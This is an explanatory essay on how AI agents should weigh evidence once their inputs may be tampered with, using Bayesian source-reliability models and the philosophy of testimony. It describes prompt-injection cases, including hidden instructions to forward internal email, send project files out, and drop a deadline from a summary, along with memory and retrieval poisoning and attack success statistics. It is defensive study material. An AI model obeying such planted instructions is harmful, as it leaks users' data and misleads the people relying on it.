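# How AI agents should revise beliefs after learning their inputs may be compromised

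## Compromised inputs and the terms needed to reason about them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and reading the results before it chooses its next step. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a Schneier on Security essay about the security of this cycle, uses Anthropic's definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop". Strangers wrote much of what an agent reads, and an adversary may have written some of it. An agent that discovers this must avoid obeying the adversary. It must also revise its beliefs, deciding how far to lower its confidence in what it read, which earlier conclusions to reopen, and how much trust later material can restore.

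### One stream of text

A language model acts on its context, the text it is given when it produces its next words. An agent's context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. Many agents also have a long-term memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memories, describes how they work. Before a session, the memory system searches its store for items relevant to the new request and adds them to the request. During the session, the model alternates between actions and observations. Afterwards, the system writes a record of the session to the store, and it may first extract facts or merge them with older entries. A source, meaning whatever supplies a claim to the agent, can therefore be a web page, a document store, a tool, another agent, or a note the agent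 saved in an earlier session.

The system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved content reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. A conventional database can take commands through one channel and a customer's details through another, so that nothing typed into the "name" field runs as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data, and *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) says that an agent has "no structural mechanism" for telling the three kinds of input apart. Developers can make attacks harder by wrapping retrieved text in markers and instructing the model to treat everything inside as data. But the markers are also text, and Schneier on Security points out that attackers can write their own. The model has to infer from the words whether a sentence on a web page is information or an instruction, and it can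 get this wrong.

### Four kinds of compromise

A compromised source is one whose content an adversary has been able to write or alter. The best-known attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which the adversary places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent treats them as commands. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to.

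Some injections aim to falsify what the agent writes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in industrial paperwork, including customs classification and hazard sheets. Attacks it classes as falsification succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while attempts to extract data succeeded in 61% to 71%. Falsification matters for belief because somebody else will read the paperwork and see the false statement without the injected instruction that produced it.

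Poisoned retrieval means placing false or misleading documents where an agent's search will find them. These documents can mislead the agent without containing any commands, in which case a filter that looks for commands won't catch them. The agent can report such a document accurately and still be wrong about the world.

False entries in long-term memory last longer. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes the security analyst David Kasabji as saying that the planted item may come back weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with". Yang and colleagues describe an email that misrepresents a user's wishes about where to send invoices. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every invoice from then on. The memory system may keep the planted text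 word for word, reword it, or keep a fragment, so the stored version may not resemble the original. If the agent acts on the entry, its record of that session can become another entry with the same content. Provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what it passed through, tends to get lost in this process, and without it a claim from a stranger's email looks like the agent's own knowledge.

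In the last kind, an adversary who controls what the agent sees can mislead it by showing it only some of the true information and leaving out the rest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario from a public attack competition run by the security company Gray Swan. A marketing email contained an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Every sentence of the resulting summary could be true, in which case a second agent relying on it would find nothing to correct and would miss the deadline.

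### How often injections succeed

Known injections rarely work against a strong recent model. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks, the success rate against Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, was 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% within fifteen attempts. The lowest fifteen-attempt rate for any other developer's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

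Those rates are for a fixed list of attacks. When Gray Swan instead used an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, it succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic's safety filters divert some requests to an older model, which answered nearly all of the requests in that test, so the result reflects the product more than the new model. Measured rates also depend on how success is scored. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* re-scored one set of recorded runs and found a 1.2% success rate, compared with 21.7% from a cruder scorer that counted any use of the attacker's chosen tool.

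These figures measure how often an agent obeys an injection that is certainly there, not how likely a given page is to have been tampered with. Dziemian and colleagues state that their rates, 0.5% to 8.5% across thirteen models, are an upper bound on vulnerability under conditions that favour the attacker, rather than the frequency of attacks in the world. An agent deciding whether to believe a page needs some estimate of how common tampering is, which it cannot get from a low attack success rate.

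### A wiki page with a hidden instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent whether version 4.2 of a software library fixes a known security flaw. The agent finds the project's wiki, where the page on the flaw reads "fixed in 4.2". It also finds a line lower on the page, invisible to human readers, telling AI agents to send project files to an outside address. The agent ignores the line.

Most security tests would end there, with a failed attack. But the user still wants to know about version 4.2. The words "fixed in 4.2" appear on a page where an attacker has added text, and refusing the command doesn't settle whether those words are true.

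Experiments that count how often a model obeys planted commands generally don't show whether it believes the rest of the input. In one set of 43 attacks, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* found that a model reached the planted text 41 times and declined to follow it every time. That result is consistent with the model believing everything else on the page or none of it. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), which tested an agent framework over 14,560 runs, does put unclear cases in a separate category. By one of its two scoring methods, 5.6% of runs ended in a completed attack. In another 21.6%, the tainted content reached the model, but the run didn't meet the criteria for even a partial success. The paper recommends reviewing those runs.

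There is some evidence that resisting an injection and working well in its presence are different skills. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for only 8.4% of attacks, yet its score on its assigned tasks dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% when injections were present. It might have abandoned tasks, discarded good data along with the bad, or accepted some of the bad data, and a task score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

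The benchmarks also tend to make the text surrounding an attack safer than it would be in practice. Yang and colleagues append the attacker's words to a genuine tool result and leave the rest unchanged, so an agent in their test would be right to keep trusting the rest. On a real wiki, the rest of a tampered page may also be unreliable, and an agent that refuses the attacker's instructions must still decide whether to use it.

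### What the agent may learn

A warning is any information that a source may be compromised, whether it comes from a detector, a person or the agent's own reading. Warnings differ in how much they pin down. With the wiki, the agent might learn any of the following:

- One passage is malicious. The agent reads the hidden line and recognizes it, or a detector flags it. Anthropic runs detectors of this sort, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.
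- A whole source is suspect. The project's maintainers announce that an outsider had editing rights to the wiki throughout October. No particular sentence looks wrong, and any sentence edited that month might be.
- Something is wrong, but nobody knows where. A monitor reports that exactly one of the forty documents the agent read today contained planted text. With nothing else to go on, each document has a 1 in 40 chance of being the bad one. That is too little to justify discarding any of them and too much to forget.
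- A conclusion already drawn rested on bad input. Yesterday the agent told the user to upgrade and saved a note reading "4.2 is safe". Today it learns about the wiki. The page has left its context, but the note is still in memory.

One discovery can involve more than one of these. The hidden line is a malicious passage, and it is also evidence about the page, because whoever put it there had some access to the page. How strong that evidence is depends on the kind of access. If the line is in a comment box open to the public, the attacker may have been unable to change the words "fixed in 4.2". If it is in the body of the article, the attacker could have written those words too.

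### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

Measuring how far a belief should move requires a scale. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and are zero at a credence of 0.5, positive above it and negative below.

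The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. By Bayes's rule it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before searching, the agent has credence 0.5 that 4.2 fixes the flaw, which is odds of 1. Suppose also that the wiki shows "fixed in 4.2" with probability 0.9 if the fix is real (maintainers sometimes forget to update the page) and with probability 0.1 if it is not (they sometimes announce too early). The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. When the agent reads "fixed in 4.2", but before it notices the hidden line, its odds rise to 9 and its credence to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Its log-odds rise from 0 to about 2.2 (using natural logarithms).

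Log-odds are convenient because separate pieces of evidence add up. Suppose the page had listed three passed test runs instead of giving a verdict. The flaw is intermittent, so suppose also that a fixed version passes a given test with probability 0.9 and an unfixed one with probability 0.3. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and adds about 1.1 to the log-odds. If the runs are independent and no others took place, their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.96.

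Now suppose the person who wrote the page ran twenty tests and posted three that passed. An unfixed version would yield at least three passes out of twenty about 96.5% of the time, and a fixed version practically always. The likelihood ratio for the three posted passes is then roughly 1/0.965, or 1.04, so the agent's credence should go from 0.5 to 0.51. The three results are still true, but they have lost nearly all their value as evidence because the page would almost always look the same whether or not the version was fixed.

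A likelihood ratio depends on the process that put an observation in front of the agent as well as on the observation's wording. A warning gives the agent information about that process. Selective truth counts as a compromise because the process that selects which true statements the agent sees affects their likelihood ratios.

### What "belief" means for a language model

People report their credences badly, but we roughly understand what they are reporting. This is less clear for a language model, so "belief" needs a measurable definition. Two are workable. One is the probability the model states when asked, for example, "How likely is it that 4.2 fixes the flaw?" The other is how often it gives a particular answer. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so an experimenter can ask a model the same yes-or-no question a hundred times, each time in a fresh copy of the same context,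 and count how often it answers "yes". Neither definition requires a view on whether the model has anything like an inner life.

A model's stated probability and its answers can disagree without either being a mistake. A model that treats the fix as 70% likely and always gives the more likely answer will say "yes" every time. If a model lowers its stated probability from 0.9 to 0.6 after reading the hidden line but still always answers "yes", the warning had a large effect on its stated probability and none on its answers. Whether the agent passes on the probability or the answer may matter a good deal to the user deciding whether to install version 4.2.

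## How far a warning should lower confidence

An agent that discovers the hidden line on the wiki page loses a reason to believe that version 4.2 of the library fixes the flaw, but it gains no reason to believe the flaw remains. The line is evidence only about the page, because whether version 4.2 fixes the flaw doesn't depend on who has edited the wiki.

*Defeasible Reasoning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, explains this difference. Much ordinary reasoning is defeasible, meaning new information can force someone to withdraw a conclusion without giving up any premise. A person who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white. A black swan overturns the conclusion, but the earlier swans were still white. Pollock calls such information a defeater. The black swan is a rebutting defeater because it supports the opposite claim. An undercutting defeater removes the support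 that a piece of evidence gave, without supporting the opposite claim. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom the listener considers very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has given the listener no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert may be right by accident, but the listener can no longer rely on his report.

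The warning about the wiki undercuts the claim "fixed in 4.2" by removing the agent's reason to believe it, whereas a test in which the known exploit still worked against version 4.2 would rebut it. An agent can err by keeping the belief just because nothing has contradicted it. It can also err by concluding that 4.2 is still vulnerable because a page under an attacker's control called it fixed. That conclusion treats the attacker's claim as good evidence that the opposite is true, which requires a further premise about what the attacker was trying to do.

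If the wiki page is worth nothing as evidence, the agent should go back to the credence it would have had without reading it, and that credence need not be 0.5. If the agent had already seen a changelog that made the fix 80% likely, discarding the page should return its credence to 0.8.

An undercutting defeater can itself be defeated. If the listener learns that Simon was lying, Herbert's report counts again. In Pollock's basic scheme an argument is either defeated or undefeated, but most warnings only make tampering more probable, so an agent also needs a way to remove part of the support.

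### Trust before any warning

How much support a warning can remove depends on how far the agent could trust the page before the warning. Philosophers treat this as a question about testimony, meaning anything one party tells another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the dispute over trusting testimony to David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Hume held that people trust reports because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Reid answered that children trust what they hear before they have made any such observations, and that they are right to.

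The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the modern positions. Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, for thinking the testimony reliable. They also require that the hearer have no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason to doubt the testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Reid, keep only this second condition, so they hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them until a reason for doubt arises.

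Reductionists argue that trusting testimony by default permits gullibility, because it would let someone believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website as long as nothing seemed amiss. AI agents encounter many of their sources in roughly this way. Opponents reply that requiring reasons to trust a source rules out too much. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. And anyone who tried to check whether testimony is reliable in general would soon have to rely on more testimony.

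Reductionists and non-reductionists both require that the report have no undefeated defeater, so after a warning neither lets the agent go on believing the wiki as though it had learned nothing. They differ over what would justify believing the report again. For a non-reductionist, the warning suspends the agent's permission to believe the report, and proof of a false alarm restores it. A reductionist also has to ask whether the agent's positive reasons for trusting the report survive. Suppose the agent trusted the wiki because its past entries had matched the code. That record belongs to the maintainers, so if an outsider may have written the sentence about 4.2, the agent needs to know who wrote it before the record can support it.

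Philosophers also disagree about whether hearers must watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. Elizabeth Fricker argues that they have a duty to do so, and that a presumptive right to trust leaves no room for this duty. Goldberg and Henderson reply that a non-reductionist, who accepts such a right, can require the same alertness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that much of this dispute may be about terminology. If Goldberg and Henderson are right, even an agent that trusts by default should check its inputs for tampering.

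Default trust is less justified on the web, though, than it was for the children Reid described. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, observe that what people say is presumably true more often than not, because communication would otherwise not be worth the trouble. That reasoning only covers pages that somebody wrote to inform a reader, so it gives an agent no reason to trust a page that an adversary wrote for agents to find.

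Neither side says how much a warning should lower confidence. In a probabilistic model, they disagree only about the probability that the source is reliable before the warning arrives. Once that probability is set, the effect of the warning can be calculated.

### The Bovens–Hartmann model

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, asked how readings from a doubtful instrument can support a hypothesis. In its simplest form their model needs three numbers:

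- h, the credence in the claim before the report
- r, the probability that the source is reliable
- a, the probability that an unreliable source asserts the claim anyway

The model is heavily idealized. It assumes that a reliable source always reports the truth, and that an unreliable source asserts the claim with the same probability a whether the claim is true or false. It also assumes that, before the report, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are independent. In the wiki example, whether 4.2 fixes the flaw would have no bearing on whether an attacker gained access to the page.

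Suppose the claim is true. The source is reliable with probability r, in which case it certainly asserts the claim. With probability 1 − r it is unreliable, and then it asserts the claim with probability a. Together:

probability of the report if the claim is true = r + (1 − r)a

If the claim is false, a reliable source never asserts it, and only the unreliable route is left:

probability of the report if the claim is false = (1 − r)a

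Bayes's rule weights the first of these by h and the second by 1 − h. The new credence is the first product's share of the total:

credence after the report = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

The likelihood ratio is easier to read. Dividing the first probability by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

The ratio never drops below 1. As r falls towards 0, the ratio falls towards 1 and the credence returns to h, its value before the report. So in this model, distrust can at most cancel the support the report gave. A larger a also makes the ratio smaller, so a report is weaker evidence if the source would probably have made it anyway.

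### From 0.95 to 0.60

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. As before, the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in the fix. It puts the chance that an attacker controls the page at 10%, so r = 0.9. It knows nothing about what such an attacker would write, and sets a = 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1 + 9/0.5 = 19, and on reading "fixed in 4.2" the agent reaches a credence of 19/20, or 0.95. (The earlier calculation with this page gave 0.9, because it allowed honest maintainers to make mistakes and left out attackers.)

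Now suppose a detector flags the page, and that it flags 90% of compromised pages and 2.5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 pages like this one, 100 are compromised, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 22 or 23 of the 900 sound pages. So about four in five flagged pages are compromised. In terms of odds, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.025 = 36, which moves the odds of compromise from 1:9 to 36:9, or 4:1.

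That makes r = 0.2. The report's likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1 + 0.25/0.5 = 1.5, and the agent's credence in the fix falls from 0.95 to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60.

A credence of 0.60 that the fix is real is correct even though the page is probably compromised. There is one chance in five that the page is sound, in which case the fix is real. If the page is compromised, it provides no evidence about the fix, so the probability stays at its earlier value of 0.5. The combined probability is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

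How far a warning should lower confidence depends heavily on how common tampering is, even if the agent knows exactly how good the detector is. If only one page in a thousand were compromised, the same alarm would leave the agent with a 3.5% chance of compromise and a credence of 0.98.

The idealization about honest sources causes less error. Bovens and Hartmann also give a fuller version, which adds a "testable consequence" between the claim and the report. This consequence is more likely if the claim is true. Here it could be that the maintainers believe they have fixed the flaw, with probability 0.9 if they have and 0.1 if they haven't. With these numbers, the agent's credence starts at 0.86 and falls to 0.58 after the alarm. Allowing for honest mistakes lowers the credence by 0.09 before the alarm but only 0.02 afterwards, when most of the doubt is about the attacker.

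### What the attacker wants

What an attacker would write depends on its purpose, but setting a = 0.5 assumes the attacker chooses at random with even odds. The table therefore repeats the calculation for four kinds of attacker, keeping r at 0.9 before the alarm and 0.2 after it.

| What an attacker in control of the page does | Credence in the fix before the alarm | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|
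| Writes "fixed" or "not fixed" at random | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Writes "fixed" whatever the truth | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Writes "fixed" only if the flaw is still there | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Leaves the maintainers' sentence alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Somebody who has planted a backdoor in version 4.2 and wants people to install it would write "fixed" whatever the truth. Once that person controls the page, the word carries no information. Somebody who wants users to stay exposed to the old flaw behaves differently. If the flaw is still there, this attacker announces a fix, and if 4.2 really does fix it, the attacker denies it so that nobody upgrades. From such a person "fixed" is evidence of the opposite, and the agent should drop to 0.20. A thief who only wants project files has no stake in the sentence about 4.2 and would leave it alone, which fits the hidden line in the example rather well. (The credence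 of 1.00 in that row comes from the assumption that honest maintainers never err.)

Before the alarm, the agent could ignore the attacker's aim because the four credences all lay between 0.90 and 1.00. After the alarm, they range from 0.20 to 1.00, so when a page is probably compromised, the attacker's aim matters more than anything else in the calculation.

An agent will rarely know the attacker's aim, so it has to average over the possible aims. Suppose it thinks that, if the page is compromised, the thief and the person with the backdoor are equally likely to have done it. Then the page is certain to read "fixed" if the fix is real, and has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 probability of reading "fixed" if it isn't. The agent's credence that the fix is real should then be 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

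By the same arithmetic, an agent should believe the reverse of what a suspect source asserts only if the attacker's probability of writing "fixed" when it is false exceeds its probability of writing "fixed" when it is true by more than r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2, the difference must exceed 0.25. At r = 0.5 or more, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so an agent that thinks a source is at least as likely to be sound as compromised should never reverse its claims. When r is below 0.5, the agent still needs reason to think that this attacker tends to assert the opposite of what is true.

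Agents rarely have such grounds. An attacker has to know whether the fix works to lie about it consistently, and many won't. If attackers expected agents to reverse whatever a tampered page asserts, they could mislead them by writing the truth and leaving a clumsy injection next to it.

### Why the warning has to go in first

In the example, the agent read the page before the detector flagged it, so its credence is already 0.95 when it learns that r should be 0.2. It could use this new value in several ways.

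The agent should remove the report's effect, returning its credence to 0.5, then set r to 0.2 and count the report once. If it applies the lower reliability only to what it reads from now on, its credence stays at 0.95, which is the error of keeping the belief. Starting from 0.95 and counting the report again at the lower reliability is worse. The report's likelihood ratio is now 1.5, which is still above 1, so the warning raises the agent's credence to 0.97.

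Merdes and colleagues explain that the error arises because the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source start out independent but become dependent once the report arrives. After the page reads "fixed", the fix is certain if the page is sound and has a probability of 0.5 if it isn't. An agent that tracks this dependence can process the alarm after the report and still get the right answer. The alarm lowers the probability that the page is sound from 0.9 to 0.2, which gives a credence of 0.60 in the fix, as before. An agent that has stored only 0.95 for the claim and 0.9 for the page can't do this, because it has no record of how much the first number depended on the second.

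Merdes and colleagues call it global updating when an agent evaluates all its reports together from the original starting values, and local updating when it carries forward only its latest credence and level of trust. The order in which evidence arrives affects the result of local updating but not of global updating. Local updating also gives some reports too much weight and others too little. Merdes and colleagues doubt that people could manage global updating, because it requires remembering every report and recomputing after each one.

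A report bears on the reliability of its own source, but the agent should set r using only evidence from outside the report, to avoid counting the report twice. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the probability that a source is reliable, given that it has asserted the claim, is hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]. At h = 0.5 and a = 0.5 this equals r, so reading "fixed" doesn't change the agent's estimate of the page's reliability. If the agent had thought a fix very unlikely, with h = 0.1, the claim would lower that estimate from 0.9 to 0.64. The agent should use 0.64 when it judges other claims on the page, but it should calculate its credence in the fix from the original 0.9, which gives 0.68. The formula for that credence already allows for the claim being implausible, so using 0.64 would penalize the page twice and give 0.34.

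People seem to revise their trust in this way without prompting. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants expected and unexpected claims, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants adjusted their view of the source according to how expected its claim was.

### Olsson's model and systematic liars

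Unlike the Bovens–Hartmann model, a model that Staffan Angere developed with Erik Olsson allows for a source that is more likely to assert a claim when it is false than when it is true. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) describes a source's reliability in this model as the probability that it asserts the claim, given that the claim is true and the source says anything at all. The model assumes that a source that speaks is just as likely to deny the claim if it is false. A source with reliability 1 is always right, one with 0.5 is right half the time, and one with 0 is always wrong. The agent's trust function is its probability distribution over all reliability values from 0 to 1.

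For the claim itself, only the mean of the trust function matters. Writing M for the mean:

credence after the report = hM / [hM + (1 − h)(1 − M)]

The likelihood ratio is M/(1 − M), so the report supports the claim if M is above 0.5, changes nothing if M is 0.5, and counts against the claim if M is below 0.5. Collins and colleagues illustrate the last case with a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than a second, which a wary customer takes as a reason to prefer the second.

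"Reliability" means different things in the two models, and anyone who confuses them can wrongly come to believe the opposite of what a source says. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, r = 0.2 means that the source has a one in five chance of being perfect and is otherwise random, which gave a credence of 0.60. In Olsson's model, M = 0.2 means that the agent expects the source to be wrong four times in five, which gives a credence of 0.20. The belief about the wiki that produced 0.60 corresponds to M = 0.6. If a tool labels a page "20% reliable", the agent needs to know which meaning applies.

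After each report, the model also revises the trust function by multiplying the weight on each reliability value x by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h) and rescaling the result. The agent's trust rises if it already thought the claim more likely true than false, and falls if it thought the claim more likely false.

With local updating, this rule can make an agent count a source's reports as evidence against what they say, without good reason. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 in the fix and is mildly trusting, with a trust function that rises in a straight line from zero and has a mean, M, of 2/3. A source makes three separate reports of "fixed". The first raises the agent's credence to 0.18 and lowers M to 0.55. The second raises the credence to 0.21 and lowers M to 0.47. Because M is now below 0.5, the third report lowers the credence to 0.19. An agent that kept all the reports and evaluated them together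 would go from 0.1 to 0.18, then 0.25, then 0.31, so the drop is due entirely to local updating.

Merdes and colleagues ran simulations to see whether either model's way of learning about a source leads to more accurate beliefs. A simulated source reported ten times on one claim, with a fixed probability of being right each time. They varied both that probability and how often the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for each combination. Both models used local updating and started with a mean trust of about two-thirds. For comparison, a third agent kept its trust fixed at 0.66. Each agent's score was the squared distance between its final credence and the truth.

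When the agents started from a credence of 0.5, the two models were almost identical in accuracy, and neither did much better than the agent that never revised its trust. All three failed against sources that were usually wrong. Although Olsson's model can represent a liar, agents using it couldn't recognize one. An agent that starts out mildly trusting can judge a source only by its consistency, and a source that repeats the same falsehood looks consistent. Starting from neutral trust doesn't help, because at M = 0.5 nothing the source says has any effect.

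The results improved somewhat when the agents knew how often claims of this kind were true and used that rate as their prior. Olsson's model then did noticeably better than the other two with unreliable sources, and its estimate of the source's reliability was close to correct when claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. Errors were still large in much of the range. With highly reliable sources and the same extreme base rates, Olsson's model did worse than the simpler agents because its expectations were so strong that it practically ignored the reports.

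An attacker on a wiki is a harder case than the simulated liar, which was wrong at a constant rate about a single claim, because somebody with editing rights can change one sentence and leave a hundred accurate. These points favour estimating r from evidence outside the page, such as a detector, an edit log or an announcement by the maintainers, rather than from how plausible the page reads. The difficulty of working out a source's reliability from its own reports is called the bootstrapping problem, and it arises again when a flagged source starts to look clean.

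### How far distrust should spread

In the calculations so far, r is the reliability of "the source", but a warning often doesn't specify what counts as the source. It could be the sentence with the hidden command, the whole page, the whole site, or everything the agent retrieved that day.

The agent should find out whether the person who planted the text could also have written the sentence it is relying on. If the hidden line is in a comment box that gives no access to the article, r for the words "fixed in 4.2" should stay near 0.9 and the credence near 0.95. If the line is in the article itself, an r of about 0.2 is reasonable. An agent that can't tell which case it faces, and thinks them equally likely, should use the average, r = 0.55, which gives a credence of about 0.78.

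The same reasoning applies to the rest of the site. An attacker who has stolen a maintainer's password can edit whatever that maintainer can edit, while one who found a hole in a single page's form may be able to edit only that page. The agent should trust a security advisory on an unrelated site as much as it did before, unless the attacker also controls something the two sites share, such as the search tool that returned them both.

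A warning can also cover everything the agent has read and still barely lower confidence in any one item. If one unidentified document out of forty is bad, as in the earlier example, each has r = 0.975, and a claim that rests on one of them keeps a credence of about 0.99. But a conclusion that holds only if ten particular documents are sound has a 25% chance of depending on the bad one. The agent therefore has good reason to re-examine conclusions that draw on many documents, even though it has little reason to drop any single claim.

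*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model that correctly identifies malicious instructions in an external document should keep using the document's other content. Its answer is "Probably not in many settings." This is a judgement in a position paper, with no experiment behind it, and the paper adds that research on making models robust has not fully resolved the question.

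An agent can make partial use of a suspect page. For example, it may need a company's fourth-quarter revenue from a web page that may contain injected text. A small program can accept a number only if it comes from the right cell of the right table, and ignore any free-form paragraphs. This is a good defence against planted prose, but it gives no protection against an attacker who can edit the cell.

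*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for the narrower response, which is to cut out the injection and use the rest. The method splits a contaminated text into segments at points where the meaning shifts, then uses a detector trained on fragments to find segments that contain injected instructions. It also searches near those segments for injected data, meaning text that doesn't fit with what follows it. After removing both, the system attempts the original task with the remaining text.

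Removing the injected text restored most of the lost performance. On a sentiment-analysis task, the model scored 0.94 with clean text, 0.40 under attack and 0.88 after the removal. On a set of simulated office tasks, the scores were 0.68, 0.30 and 0.63. On most tasks, the score after removal was 85% to 100% of the clean score. The exception was a set of tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the method missed more of the injected text and the score recovered to about 80% of the clean score.

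Those scores don't measure whether the rest of a tampered page is true. Jia and colleagues made each contaminated text by adding an injection to a clean one, so removing the injection perfectly always left sound text. The test could detect injected text that was left in and good text that was cut, but not false facts elsewhere, because the attacker never added any. A test for false facts would have the attacker plant a command and also change "not fixed" to "fixed" three paragraphs earlier, then score the agent on whether it believed the change.

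The paper's threat model lets the attacker alter only part of the text, because locating an injection is pointless if the attacker controls all of it. The paper also acknowledges that the method would have limited effect against misinformation that contains no instructions. In its example, somebody adds a complaint about the storyline to a review that reads "I like this book", and the complaint contains no instruction for a detector or locator to find. So the results support using the rest of the text when the agent has separate grounds for thinking that the attacker couldn't edit it. They don't provide those grounds, and the caution of Xiang and colleagues still applies to pages where the attacker could have edited anything.

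Discarding the whole page also has drawbacks. Jia and colleagues point out that if a service rejects every contaminated input, an attacker can in effect shut it down. An attacker could also use the policy to suppress specific information. For example, someone who wants users to stay on an old, vulnerable version could plant an obvious injection on the page that truthfully announces the fix, and every agent that discards tampered pages would then ignore the announcement. An agent that discounts the page is less exposed to this attack than one that discards it, though at r = 0.2 the difference in confidence is only 0.60 versus 0.50.

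An agent that knows who wrote what can make a better choice than either. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues split an injection across three reviews in each set of ten product reviews. A standard detector, applied to each review separately, missed 69% of the bad reviews under one attack and 82% under another. Their own method, which examines reviews in groups, missed 2% and 4% and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the good ones. Since each review belongs to a user, the service can drop everything a malicious user wrote and keep the other reviews whole. The agent can do the same with a wiki that has an edit history, by checking whether the account that added the hidden line also edited the sentence about version 4.2.

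## When the agent's own reasoning may have been affected

The calculations so far treat a compromised page as a source that may contain false claims, and they assume that the agent weighs the evidence soundly once it has decided how far to trust each source. Injected text can break this assumption. A language model processes the suspect page in the same context it uses for reasoning, so a planted sentence can change how it interprets everything else, including how readily it notices other planted text.

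Suppose the hidden line on the wiki instead says "Bug reports against 4.2 are spam from a competitor." The agent then opens the project's issue tracker, which the attacker can't edit, and finds a report that the exploit still works. If the hidden line makes the agent read that report less carefully, the attacker has weakened good evidence from a site that nobody tampered with, and the agent can't undo that by giving the wiki no weight as a source.

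Two agents illustrate the difficulty (the numbers are again invented). Both start from a credence of 0.5, find the hidden line only after reaching a verdict, and then discard the wiki entirely. Both have read release notes on a separate site, which are nine times as likely to announce a fix if there is one as if there isn't. Each has also set aside one exploit report because it seemed to concern version 4.1.

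The careful agent is right about its report, and its evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in the fix. The misled agent's report is actually about 4.2, but the hidden line led the agent to misread it. Such a report is 81 times as likely if the flaw remains, so the correct odds for the fix are 9/81 and the correct credence is 0.1. Yet both agents have a credence of 0.9 and would explain it in the same words.

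### Evidence about one's own thinking

The hidden line gives both agents higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether they can rely on their own evidence or reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that authors understand the term differently, and much of the debate relies on example cases.

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes several cases in which people learn that their own reasoning may be impaired. In one, a doctor prescribes a treatment, and a nurse then tells her that she, the doctor, has been awake for 36 hours. In another, a volunteer hears that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that they put a drug in his coffee that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, while feeling normal.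 Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident, even if he is one of the 20% who are immune.

*Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (Lasonen-Aarnio, 2013) gives a version in which a climber in the Himalayas has checked her anchor and rope several times before a descent. She then learns that she may have mild hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while making it seem perfectly fine.

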